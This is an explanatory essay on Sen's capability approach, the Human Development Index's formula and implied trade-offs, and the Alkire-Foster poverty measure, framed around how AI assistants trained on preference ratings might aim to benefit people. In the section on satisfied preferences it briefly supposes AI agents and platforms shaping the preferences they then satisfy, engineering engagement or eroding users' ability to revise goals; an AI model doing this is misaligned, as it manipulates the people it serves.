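# The capability approach in measurement, and its lessons for AI that is meant to benefit people

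## Capabilities, functionings and preferences

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly, read, get about and take part in the life of their community. On this view, income matters because of what people can do with it, and feeling content is one of many good things in a life. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Since 1990 the United Nations has published measures that draw on the approach, including the best known, the Human Development Index.

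Suppose a developer wants an AI system to benefit people, and benefit is not simply whatever people choose or rate highly. The capability approach bears on the question of what the developer should measure. Economists and statisticians have worked on the same question for countries and households for more than three decades.

Much of the training of AI assistants currently relies on people's choices and ratings. A developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to a large number of these comparisons. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B rises with r(A) − r(B). The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly. A variant called direct preference optimization adjusts the assistant on the comparisons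 directly, without a separate reward model. Developers also use other signals, such as automatic tests of whether a program runs. But where human comparisons are the signal, the assistant learns to produce what raters prefer, and the training does not require anyone to observe whether an answer left its user better off.

### One bicycle, two people

Writers on capability often use a bicycle as an example. Suppose two women, Ana and Bea, each live a few kilometres from work and are given identical bicycles. Ana can ride wherever and whenever she likes, but Bea lives in a town where men harass women who ride after dark.

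The bicycle is a resource. Riding to work is a functioning, which is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. The harassment is a conversion factor, a condition that determines how much functioning a person gets from a given resource. Conversion factors can be personal (a bad knee, never having learned to ride), social (custom, law, how other people behave) or environmental (a road that floods). A capability is the real opportunity for one functioning, while "capability" without the article means the whole set of functionings a person could achieve and choose between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the case of a citizen who has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

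The notation is short. Write x for the resources a person holds and f for a way of using them. She picks f from a set F of the ways open to her, and conversion factors decide what F contains. Her achieved functionings are then

b = f(x)

and her capability set is everything she could have achieved:

Q = { f(x) : f in F }.

Sen's own version has more parts, which *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) sets out in full. Sen first converts goods into characteristics (a bicycle provides transport), then converts the characteristics into functionings. Since the characteristics are the same whoever owns the bicycle, f can act on x directly. Sen also lets x range over every bundle of goods the person could obtain, whereas the bicycle example holds x fixed.

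Now let b record two things, getting to work by bicycle and visiting friends in the evening, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ana's set is {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}. Bea's is {(0,0), (1,0)}. On a day when both ride to work and then stay home in the evening, b is (1,0) for each of them. They have the same resources and achieved functionings, and differ only in Q. Sen thinks this difference matters, just as it matters whether a person is fasting or starving, even if both are equally undernourished. Basu and López-Calva would ideally want to know both the set and the point the person chose from it, though surveys mostly record the point.

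Ana's set contains everything in Bea's and more, so Ana has the larger capability whatever value anyone places on evening visits. If Bea had some option that Ana lacked, neither set would contain the other, and nobody could rank their capabilities without saying how much each option matters.

### The case against measuring resources

Counting bicycles is much easier than finding out what people can do with them. Sen's argument that it is still the wrong measure goes like this:

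1. How well a person lives depends on the life that person leads, and resources are means to it.
2. People need different amounts of a resource to reach the same functioning.
3. These differences are large and common.
4. So people with equal resources can lead very unequal lives, and a measure of resources will report them as equal.

The measure can even rank people in the wrong order. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines two poor people. The richer one buys and eats more food, but has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and ends up more undernourished than the other. It would be odd to insist that the richer person has the higher standard of living. The goods needed for the same functioning, such as appearing in public without shame, can also vary between societies. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, who observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would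 be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, whereas the Greeks and Romans had managed without linen.

Sen also notes that the British death rate fell quite steadily between 1780 and 1820, while measures of working-class prosperity barely rose. From 1820 to 1840 prosperity seems to have risen a little, but the death rate stopped falling and then rose. Figures for a whole population cannot isolate conversion from everything else that changed in those decades, but they do show that resources and survival did not always improve together.

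The strength of the argument depends mostly on how large and common the differences between people are. In 1979 Sen was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed judging people's advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Sen concedes that an index of such goods might do quite well if people were basically alike. But he argues that needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size, so the problem extends beyond a few hard cases.

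According to Basu and López-Calva, Ronald Dworkin defended equality of resources because it leaves people responsible for their own life plans and avoids a paternalistic streak in the capability view. Someone who shares that worry, but accepts that goods are only means, would naturally ask next how far people get what they themselves want.

### The case against measuring satisfied preferences

Preference satisfaction is the view that a person is better off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Most welfare economists still treat it as a major constituent or indicator of welfare, according to Fumagalli, in *Preferences versus Opportunities*. It also escapes the objection to resources, because it looks at what goods do for the person who has them. Sen's argument against it is different:

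1. If satisfied preferences are the measure, then two people whose preferences are equally satisfied fare equally well.
2. People who live with deprivation often stop wanting what they cannot expect to get.
3. So a deprived person with small wants can be as fully satisfied as a well-placed person with large ones.
4. The deprived person is not faring as well.
5. So satisfied preferences are not the measure.

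A preference lowered to fit poor circumstances is called an adaptive preference. Evidence can support or undermine the psychological claim that people lower their wants, but the claim that a contented but deprived person fares worse is a moral judgement, which Sen defends with cases. In *Equality of What?* he describes a disabled man who is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because he has a cheerful temperament or expects a reward after death. The man has the same goods as other people and is content, so neither a measure of resources nor a measure of satisfaction would show a disadvantage. Anyone who thinks he has a claim to help because he cannot move about must be relying on a third kind of information, which Sen called "basic capabilities".

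Sen treats choice separately from desire, and his remarks on choice apply fairly directly to AI systems trained on comparisons between answers. People choose things for the sake of their country, their football team or a great-aunt, so a choice does not always show what benefits the chooser. Choices also give no direct way to compare one person's benefit with another's. A further problem in AI training is that the rater who compares two answers is often not the person who will use either.

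Sen describes utility and the standard of living as "second cousins rather than siblings". He accepts that happiness is valuable and that desires are evidence of what people value. But he rejects using either as the only measure, especially for comparisons between people, because those with the least learn to lower their expectations, and both measures then consistently understate their deprivation.

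In Sen's cases, preferences adapt to poverty or custom, and the person doing the measuring plays no part in that process. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends the argument to systems that help produce the preferences they then satisfy. A platform might learn which emotional states keep people engaged, or make leaving psychologically difficult. An AI agent might pursue a person's stated goal while gradually reducing that person's ability to revise it. High satisfaction could then be partly a product of the system, which makes it poor evidence of benefit. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues from the weaker premise that preferences are unstable, and concludes that they cannot be an adequate basis for alignment on their own. Instability alone does not seem enough to support this, because a preference that will change next year may still be a good guide this year, and the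 natural response is to keep asking people what they prefer.

### Who is to say that a preference is adaptive?

The evidence on how often people adapt in this way is mixed. Ingrid Robeyns reviews it in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. She cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that people's aspirations varied with their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But David Clark judged in 2009 that studies from developing countries gave the adaptation argument only limited support.

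Even Burchardt's result can be read in more than one way. A sixteen-year-old who leaves school because the family needs a wage may want an education as much as anyone. Serene Khader, who defines an adaptive preference partly by its conflict with a person's basic flourishing, warns that observers may mistake such an outside constraint for a state of mind. She adds that they may also misread a trade-off between different goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class.

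These mistakes lead to the best reply to Sen's second argument. Even if deprivation distorts what people want, an outsider's judgement of their good is not necessarily less distorted. The outsider knows less about the person's situation, may have interests of their own, and does not live with the result. Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, finds a tension in Sen's position, which values individual freedom but distrusts people's actual desires. Sen ties well-being to the freedom to choose what a person "has reason to" desire, and someone has to decide what that covers. Sugden fears that society, or the theorists, will decide it and then restrict people's liberty accordingly. An AI developer who tries to improve users' lives against their stated preferences is in the same position as the outsider, but could misjudge many more people.

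The standard defence is that the approach aims at capability and leaves functioning to the individual. If Bea's options are widened, she can still stay at home in the evening. Qizilbash, in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, argues that Sugden's objection succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen, and that Nussbaum also leaves people free to act on any desire as long as they do no harm. This answers the charge of coercion fairly well, but it does less to justify the choice of which options to widen. Nussbaum, who drew up a list of ten central capabilities, admits in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that the list goes against preferences many women have had about their own lives. Sen would leave the selection to public reasoning, but Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, objects that this assumes deliberation is valuable, which no deliberation has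 established.

Robeyns points out that adaptation is also a problem within the capability approach. A group brought up to expect little may leave important capabilities off its list, and a person may ignore a real option because she believes it is not meant for someone like her. Given Sen's argument and the reply to it, a measure should neither rely on preference satisfaction alone nor ignore what people say about their own lives. Those who build a measure have to be open enough about their choices that the people it describes can object.

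### The decisions every measure has to make

There are six of these choices, and a designer who skips one has usually made it by default.

- Dimensions are the parts of life that count, such as health or mobility. People do and are so many things that any short selection, as Basu and López-Calva admit, risks looking idiosyncratic.
- Indicators are the observable quantities that stand in for dimensions. Food purchases would be a bad indicator of nourishment for Sen's man with the parasite, and body weight might be a better one.
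- Scales turn an indicator into a number. Literacy can be a matter of yes or no, but Basu and Foster proposed counting an illiterate person who lives with a literate one as only partly deprived, since the household shares some of the benefit.
- Weights say how much one dimension counts against another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* imagines four people who value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. All four prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to the reverse. Ask whether three more units of literacy would make up for losing one of health, and they split: one says yes, one is indifferent and two say no.
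- Cutoffs fix the level below which a person counts as deprived. Sen thought basic capabilities more useful for this purpose than for ranking standards of living in general.
- Data come from particular people at a particular time. A survey that asks the head of a household whether the family owns a bicycle will not find out that his daughter may not ride it.

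## The Human Development Index and its implied trade-offs

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income into one number between 0 and 1. Its founders at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) wanted a single figure that could compete with national income for attention. Combining the three measures requires deciding how much of one makes up for a loss in another. UNDP's formula implies precise trade-offs, but for twenty years the reports that published the index never stated them. A World Bank economist calculated them in 2010 and found that, in the poorest country, a year of life expectancy counted as much as about 51 cents of yearly income per person.

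### How UNDP computes the index

The index has three dimensions (health, education and standard of living) and four indicators. Life expectancy at birth stands for health. Education has two indicators. Mean years of schooling is the average that adults aged 25 and over have completed, and expected years of schooling is the number that a child starting school now can expect if current enrolment patterns last. Gross national income (GNI) per head stands for the standard of living, in dollars that UNDP adjusts for price differences between countries. Income is a resource, and the index uses it as a proxy for whatever else people can do and be with money.

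UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give each indicator a minimum and a maximum, known as goalposts.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | UNDP's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 85 | No country fell below 20 in the twentieth century; 85 is a realistic aspiration |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | Societies can subsist without formal education; 18 years is about a master's degree |
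| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 15 was the projected maximum for 2025 |
| GNI per head (2021 dollars) | 100 | 75,000 | Official data miss much subsistence production near the bottom; income above the ceiling should add nothing |

Each indicator then becomes a score:

score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A life expectancy of 52.5 years is halfway between the goalposts and scores 0.5. For income, UNDP first takes the natural logarithm of the country's figure and both goalposts, on the grounds that each additional dollar does less to expand people's capabilities. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 therefore adds as much to the score as going from $20,000 to $40,000.

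The education score is the ordinary average of the two schooling scores. UNDP is happy for one to make up fully for the other here, because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get every child into school. The last step is a geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

India is a convenient case to work through. According to Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026), India's figures for 2025 were a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332 per head. With the 2025 goalposts this gives:

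- Health: (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808
- Education: (13/18 + 7.3/15) / 2 = 0.604
- Income: ln(10,332/100) / ln(75,000/100) = 0.701
- HDI: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

EdexLive's *India enters high human development category* (2026) gives the published value as 0.700. Rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference, and the close match suggests that UNDP kept the same goalposts for the 2026 edition.

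The last digit matters because UNDP classes countries at 0.700 and above as having "high human development". The published value moves India up into this group, but the value calculated from rounded inputs does not. UNDP has used this threshold since 2014 and calculated it from the median of each indicator across countries, averaged over 2004 to 2013. A country that reaches it has therefore roughly matched the middle country of that decade.

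### The change of mean in 2010

For its first twenty years, the index was the arithmetic mean of its three scores. Sagar and Najam (1998) wrote that the calculation had changed significantly only in the 1991 report, and that the index had since slipped into "a rut of conceptual complacency". They were also early advocates of multiplying the scores instead of adding them.

A drawback of the arithmetic mean is that a gain of 0.1 on income fully offsets a loss of 0.1 on health, no matter how bad health already is. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gets 0.6, the same as a country with 0.6 on all three. The geometric mean gives the uneven country 0.545 and the even one 0.6.

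UNDP switched to the geometric mean in the 2010 report. It also replaced gross domestic product with GNI, replaced older schooling indicators with the two current ones, and changed the goalposts. For a country with fairly even scores, the new mean makes little difference to the overall score. India gets 0.699, and would get 0.704 with the arithmetic mean. The choice of mean can make much more difference to how far a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another.

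### What a year of life is worth

Take a country with life expectancy L and yearly income per head Y. Suppose life expectancy falls slightly. How much extra income would bring the HDI back to where it was? Economists call the answer a marginal rate of substitution, and it is the implied trade-off between the two. Taking logarithms of the formula makes it easy to find:

ln HDI = (1/3) × [ln(L − 20) + ln(education score) + ln(ln(Y/100))] + a constant

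1. An extra year of life raises ln HDI by 1 / (3 × (L − 20)).
2. An extra dollar of income raises it by 1 / (3 × Y × ln(Y/100)).
3. Dividing the effect of a year by the effect of a dollar gives the number of dollars that a year is worth:

value of a year = Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

At an income of $1,000 per head and a life expectancy of 55, the Human Development Index trades one year of life expectancy for about $66 of yearly income per head. At $50,000 and 82 years, the rate is about $5,000. These rates apply to small changes, so the amounts for a full year are slightly different, and the poorer country would need about $70 to make up for losing one.

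The arithmetic mean gives a simpler result. With today's goalposts,

value of a year = Y × ln(75,000/100) / 65 = 0.102 × Y

so a year is worth about a tenth of income in every country below the income ceiling. The goalposts in use before 2010 gave almost the same share. The table below applies both formulas to the two invented countries, to India, and to UNDP's own worked example, Benin in 2023.

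| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | Value of a year, geometric mean | Share of income | Value of a year, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, poor | $1,000 | 55 | $66 | 6.6% | $102 |
| Benin (2023) | $3,806 | 60.8 | $339 | 8.9% | $388 |
| India (2025) | $10,332 | 72.5 | $913 | 8.8% | $1,052 |
| Invented, rich | $50,000 | 82 | $5,012 | 10.0% | $5,092 |

The maximum values have dropped out of the geometric formula, but the minimum values still strongly affect its trade-offs. If UNDP set the income floor at $300 instead of $100, a year of life in the poor country would be worth $34 instead of $66. UNDP justifies the floor on the grounds that national accounts miss subsistence production, and it is odd that a decision about missing production should halve or double the weight of a year of life. The income ceiling still matters because income above $75,000 adds nothing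 to the index. In the nine countries that exceeded this level in 2023, no amount of extra income could offset a lost year of life.

Dividing the geometric value by the arithmetic one gives a neat result:

new value / old value = income score / health score

The switch to the geometric mean therefore lowered the value of a year of life in the index wherever a country scored lower on income than on health, as poor countries usually do. UNDP wanted the geometric mean because it gives the most credit for raising whichever score is lowest. In these countries, the extra credit goes to income at the expense of health.

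### The case against the new trade-offs

This result is the main target of *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2010). Ravallion argued that most users would not realise how much the new formula had reduced the weight of longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. If a poor country's health system collapsed and life expectancy fell, its HDI could still rise with even slight economic growth.

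*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) gives his figures for longevity, based on the data in the 2010 report. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, a year of life was worth $0.51, or less than 0.3 percent of mean income. In Liberia, the next lowest, it was worth $5.51, or 1.7 percent. In the richest countries it was worth around $9,000, about a tenth of income. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person per year and shortened life expectancy by a year would have raised its HDI. The geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries in the index.

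The implied dollar value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest. This ratio combines two effects. The first is income, which was 460 times as high in the richest country. Any index that uses the logarithm of income, including the old formula, puts a higher dollar value on a year of life where incomes are higher. The second is the share of income that a year is worth, which was about 37 times as high in the richest country (17,000 divided by 460). Under the old formula, this share was the same everywhere.

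Much of the factor of 37 is an accident of where the income floor was set. In 2010 the floor was $163 and Zimbabwe's income was about $176, so its income score was almost zero and a few cents made a large proportional difference to it. With the present floor of $100, the same data would raise the value of a year of life from 51 cents to about $3.70, or 2 percent of income, and the factor would fall from 37 to about 5. But the direction of Ravallion's finding does not depend on Zimbabwe. In the invented country, whose income of $1,000 is well above the present floor, a year of life is still worth about a third less than under the old mean.

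Schooling has the opposite problem, as Ravallion sees it. He thought the 2010 index valued an extra year of it unreasonably highly, at many times the economic return. The same derivation gives the value under the current formula. An extra year of mean schooling adds 1/15 to one of the two schooling scores and so 1/30 to the education score, which makes it worth

Y × ln(Y/100) / (30 × education score)

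The index implies that a year of schooling is worth about $2,640 in India, or 26 percent of income per head, and 31 percent in Benin, where the education score is only 0.396. Labour economists commonly estimate that a year of schooling raises a worker's earnings by about a tenth. The index's figures are higher because, again, the geometric mean responds most to a gain in the lowest score, which in both countries is education.

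This half of the critique seems weaker. In the capability approach, an education is worth having for what it lets people understand and take part in, whether or not it raises their pay, so one would expect its value to exceed its economic return. The return is a rough lower bound on that value and gives little indication of how much higher it should be.

There is no such benchmark for longevity, and Ravallion does not claim to have one. He points out that rich people can afford to spend more on living longer and usually do. He says he has not resolved the difficult question of how much of that inequality belongs in an assessment of a country's progress. He was puzzled that UNDP, after urging governments to value health for twenty years, chose a formula that put so little value on it in the places where lives are shortest.

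### Is it a mistake to put a price on the parts?

Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi used these findings to attack the HDI publicly. Francisco Rodríguez, who helped develop the 2010 version at UNDP, defended it. He and his colleagues Jeni Klugman and Hyung-Jin Choi argued that the index does not measure welfare in money, so anyone who puts a monetary value on its components has misread it.

This argument has some merit. UNDP includes income as a proxy for capabilities, and it uses the logarithm because an extra dollar expands a very poor person's capabilities far more than a rich person's. The low dollar value that the index implies for a year of life in Zimbabwe therefore partly reflects how much a dollar can do there. UNDP was also not recommending that any government trade a year of its citizens' lives for 52 cents.

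In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that Rodríguez's defence was self-contradictory. Rodríguez had called it "incorrect" even to calculate the trade-offs, but he also agreed that the old index was deficient because it assumed constant ones. If trade-offs are irrelevant to the HDI, then constant trade-offs were not a defect, and UNDP had no reason to change the mean.

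That reply seems right, and it is possible to go further, because the objection does not need money at all. From the derivation above, an extra year of life raises the HDI by

HDI / (3 × (L − 20))

Suppose life expectancy is 60 in two countries, one with an HDI of 0.5 and the other with 0.7. An extra year of life expectancy adds 0.0042 to the first country's HDI and 0.0058 to the second's. The same gain counts for 40 percent more in the country where people are richer or better schooled. Someone could defend this by saying that a year of life offers more to a person who has more options. But that is a serious ethical claim, and one would expect UNDP to argue for it openly.

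The index also implies a trade-off between life expectancy and schooling that does not involve income. In India, an extra year of mean schooling offsets a loss of 2.9 years of life expectancy, and in Benin, 3.4 years. The defence seems hard to apply here.

The defenders have a fair point about how to read the dollar figures, but they have not shown that the trade-offs are meaningless. Any formula that combines several things into one number has trade-offs, whether or not its designers examine them. Ravallion's most modest recommendation was that UNDP make them explicit, and the defenders have given no reason not to.

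### Better trade-offs, worse rankings

Ravallion also proposed a replacement, from a family of indices that the economist Satya Chakravarty had developed. In its basic form each score goes to a power r between 0 and 1 before the averaging:

C = (health^r + education^r + income^r) / 3

When r = 1, this formula is the old arithmetic mean. With a smaller r, a gain in one dimension counts for more when the score in that dimension is low, so the dimensions are still imperfect substitutes. But because the formula adds the scores instead of multiplying them, the credit for an extra year of life depends only on how long people already live and is no longer smaller where people are poor.

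The choice of r and the income scale is still open. As an illustration, suppose r = 1/2 and income is entered in plain dollars, since the square root already makes extra income count for less. With the current goalposts, a year of life is then worth about $170 in the invented poor country and about $960 in the rich one, compared with $66 and $5,012 under the HDI. As a share of income, a year is now worth more in the poor country than in the rich one.

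Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

How can both be true? A trade-off describes a small step from where one country stands now, while a ranking compares countries that may be very far apart, so it depends on the whole shape of the formula. Consider another invented pair:

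| | Life expectancy | Education score | Income per head | HDI | Chakravarty index (r = 1/2, income in dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 61 | 0.63 | $6,500 | 0.630 | 0.627 |
| Country Q | 40 | 0.85 | $28,000 | 0.606 | 0.696 |

People in Q are much richer than people in P but die at 40 on average. The HDI ranks P ahead, and I suspect most readers would too, whereas the Chakravarty index ranks Q well ahead. Because the HDI multiplies its component scores, one very low score greatly reduces the total. This makes a year of life count for less in a poor country, but it also prevents Q's wealth from making up for its early deaths.

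Zambrano traces the odd trade-offs and the odd rankings to particular axioms (general conditions that each formula satisfies) and shows how to build an index that avoids both problems. UNDP has not adopted such an index, and the 2025 technical notes still use the geometric mean. A designer should test both the trade-offs and the rankings a formula produces, because UNDP could not detect the problem with its trade-offs from its sensible rankings, and Ravallion's attention to trade-offs did not guarantee sensible rankings.

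### The results for 2025

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, shows that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Apart from the pandemic years, this is the slowest progress since the index began. At this pace the world would reach 0.800, the threshold for "very high human development", around 2060, instead of around 2030 as the earlier trend suggested. Iceland has the highest value at 0.975 and South Sudan the lowest at 0.410, according to *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (Mukherjee, 2026).

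The trade-offs help show how bad a rise of 0.001 is. For a country at India's level, 0.001 equals about $205 more income per head, or about two and a half months more life expectancy, with everything else unchanged. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026) reports that the world economy is still growing at its historical rate of around 2.3 percent a year. If India's income per head grew that fast, this alone would raise its HDI by about 0.001. The comparison is rough because it applies one country's figures to the world, but it suggests that health and schooling together contributed very little to the global rise. This fits the report's other findings that gains in life expectancy have slowed and that expected years of schooling have fallen in nearly a third of countries.

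Comparing ranks across editions is riskier, because UNDP revises its past figures in each one. The 2025 report ranked India 130th with 0.685, based on data for 2023, and the 2026 report ranks it 127th with 0.700. As Mukherjee notes, the revised series already puts India 127th in 2024, so the three-place difference reflects changes in the underlying statistics rather than a climb over the year. Old and missing data are a problem for every measure of this kind.

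### What a national average can hide

Every input to the HDI is a national average, so the index cannot show how lifespan, schooling and income are distributed among a country's people. UNDP publishes adjusted versions that partly address this.

The Gender Development Index divides the HDI for women by the HDI for men. UNDP sets the life expectancy goalposts five years higher for women (22.5 and 87.5) than for men (17.5 and 82.5) to allow for a biological advantage. In Ecuador women live 80.1 years on average and men 74.7, but these goalposts make their health scores nearly equal, at 0.887 and 0.879. Anyone who attributes men's shorter lives more to dangerous work or drinking than to biology would want different goalposts, which would show Ecuador's men behind in health.

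The Inequality-adjusted HDI reduces each score according to how unequally people share what it measures. UNDP uses a measure due to the economist Anthony Atkinson,

A = 1 − (geometric mean / arithmetic mean)

and multiplies each score by 1 − A. If two people have incomes of $2,000 and $8,000, the arithmetic mean is $5,000 and the geometric mean is $4,000, so A is 0.2 and the income score loses a fifth. With perfect equality A is zero and nothing changes. In India A is 0.151 for life expectancy, 0.369 for education and 0.361 for income, and together they take the HDI from 0.700 down to 0.490. That is a loss of 30 percent, compared with a global average of 21.5 percent.

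Even the adjusted index treats each dimension separately. In one country, the same tenth of the population might be ill, unschooled and poor, while in another, three different tenths might each have one of these problems. The two countries could have the same inequality in each dimension and therefore the same adjusted HDI. To tell them apart, a statistician needs data on each person's health, schooling and income from a single survey, which UNDP says is not currently possible for many countries.

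## The Alkire-Foster method of counting deprivations

A measure can tell these two countries apart if it counts each person's deprivations before averaging. In 1985 Mack and Lansley used this approach to class people in Britain as poor if they had at least three of 26 deprivations, and in 2003 a UNICEF report classed children as extremely poor if they had at least two. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster turned the practice into a general method in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009). Their method is the basis of the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP has published since 2010.

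### How the method works

The method requires a table with a row for each person i and a column for each indicator j. The entry x_ij is person i's level in indicator j.

1. Set a deprivation cutoff z_j for each indicator, such as six years of schooling.
2. Mark each person's deprivations: g_ij = 1 if x_ij is below z_j, and 0 otherwise.
3. Give each indicator a weight w_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and add up each person's weighted deprivations. The result is the person's deprivation score, c_i = Σ_j w_j g_ij.
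4. Choose a poverty cutoff k. A person is poor if c_i ≥ k.
5. Replace the score of everyone who is not poor with zero. Alkire and Foster call this step censoring.
6. Average the resulting scores over the whole population. The average is the adjusted headcount ratio, M0.

If q of the n people are poor, the headcount ratio is H = q/n. The intensity A is the average deprivation score among the poor, or their total score divided by q. Multiplying the two cancels q and leaves the total score of the poor divided by n, which is the average from step 6:

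M0 = H × A

Take four people and four equally weighted indicators, with k = 1/2. A 1 marks a deprivation.

| Person | Nutrition | Schooling | Water | Electricity | Score | Score after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dina | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Farah | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Emil and Farah are poor, so H = 2/4 = 0.5. Their average score is A = (0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625, so M0 = 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125. Averaging the last column gives the same number. M0 would be 1 if all four people were deprived in everything, so the poor in this group have 31 percent of the deprivations that the group could have.

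Under this method, unlike in the HDI, plenty in one indicator does not make up for a shortfall in another. Even if Farah had the best electricity supply in the country, her score would still be 3/4. The weights still imply trade-offs between deprivations. If Farah gets clean water but loses her electricity, M0 stays the same because the two have equal weights.

### Why the poverty cutoff lies in the middle

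Before Alkire and Foster, most measures of this kind used the union rule, which counts a person as poor if they are deprived in anything. The intersection rule counts only people who are deprived in everything. In the example, three of the four people are poor under the union rule and none are under the intersection rule.

Alkire and Foster tried their method on a 2000 survey of 19,752 Indonesian adults, using three indicators: household spending, body mass index and schooling. Under the union rule, 57.7 percent were poor, compared with 3.9 percent under the intersection rule. Requiring deprivation in at least two of the three indicators gave 22.5 percent. The union and intersection rules become less useful as indicators are added, because almost everyone is deprived in at least one and almost nobody in all of them.

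Alkire and Foster object to the union rule because a single deprivation may reflect something other than poverty. It may also reflect a mistake in the data. Suppose a survey has ten indicators, and each wrongly marks 5 percent of people as deprived, independently of the others. The union rule would then class 40 percent of people with no deprivations as poor, because 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40. A rule that required three deprivations would misclassify about 1 percent of them. The intersection rule has the opposite fault. Someone who lacks food, schooling, water and shelter but is healthy would not count as poor.

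The two countries illustrate a further reason to avoid the union rule. With equal weights, the rule gives H = 0.1 and A = 1 in the first, where all three problems fall on the same tenth of people, and H = 0.3 and A = 1/3 in the second, where they fall on different tenths. M0 is 0.1 in both. With k = 2/3, M0 is still 0.1 in the first country but falls to zero in the second. Without the cutoff, M0 is just a weighted average of the separate deprivation rates, so it doesn't respond to whether deprivations fall on the same people.

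A drawback of a middle cutoff is that the weights can greatly affect who counts as poor. Under the union and intersection rules, they make no difference. When Alkire and Foster gave household spending half the total weight and the other two indicators a quarter each, people deprived in spending alone reached a cutoff of one half. The share of Indonesians counted as poor rose from 22.5 to 34.6 percent, although nobody's circumstances had changed.

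Alkire and Foster treat the choice of k mainly as a value judgement about how many deprivations are too many. If every indicator recorded a terrible abuse of human rights and the data were very reliable, they would accept the union rule. They also allow k to be chosen for practical reasons, such as identifying roughly the poorest tenth of the population, or as many people as a budget can help. Because the choice is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, they recommend repeating the comparison at other values of k.

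They did this for American adults with four indicators from a 2004 health survey: income, self-reported health, health insurance and schooling. M0 was highest for Hispanic adults, lower for African-American adults and lowest for white adults at every cutoff k, from one deprivation to four.

### What recommends M0

M0 works with yes-or-no data and with answers that have an order but no natural scale. Surveys often ask people whether their health is poor, fair, good, very good or excellent. Numbering these answers from 1 to 5 is a convention, and a different numbering can change which group has the higher average. Suppose one person in a group answers "fair" and another "excellent", while both people in a second group answer "good". The averages are 3.5 and 3, so the first group seems healthier. If "good" is scored as 4 and "very good" as 4.5, the answers stay in the same order, but the averages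 become 3.5 and 4. M0 avoids this problem because it uses only whether each answer falls below the cutoff. If the cutoff is "good", the first group has one deprived person and the second has none under either numbering.

M0 also falls when a poor person has one fewer deprivation but is still poor. If Farah gets clean water, her score drops from 3/4 to 1/2. She is still poor, so H stays at 0.5, but A falls to 0.5 and M0 to 0.25. A government that reported only H would show no improvement. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), the research centre that produces the global index with UNDP, gives this as a reason for not relying on the headcount alone in its *Technical introduction to the AF Method*.

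Statisticians can split M0 by group as well. Suppose Carlos and Farah live in a town, and Dina and Emil in a village. M0 is 0.375 in the town and 0.25 in the village, and the population-weighted average is 0.3125. Half the people in each place are poor, so the headcounts are equal, but the poor person in the town has more deprivations.

The split by indicator uses the censored headcount h_j, which is the share of all people who are both poor and deprived in indicator j. M0 is the weighted sum of these shares:

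M0 = Σ_j w_j h_j

| Indicator | Share of people deprived | Share both poor and deprived (h_j) | Weight × h_j | Share of M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 20% |
| Schooling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.1250 | 40% |
| Water | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 20% |
| Electricity | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 20% |

Schooling and electricity have the same deprivation rate, but schooling contributes twice as much to M0 because Dina, one of the two people without electricity, is not poor.

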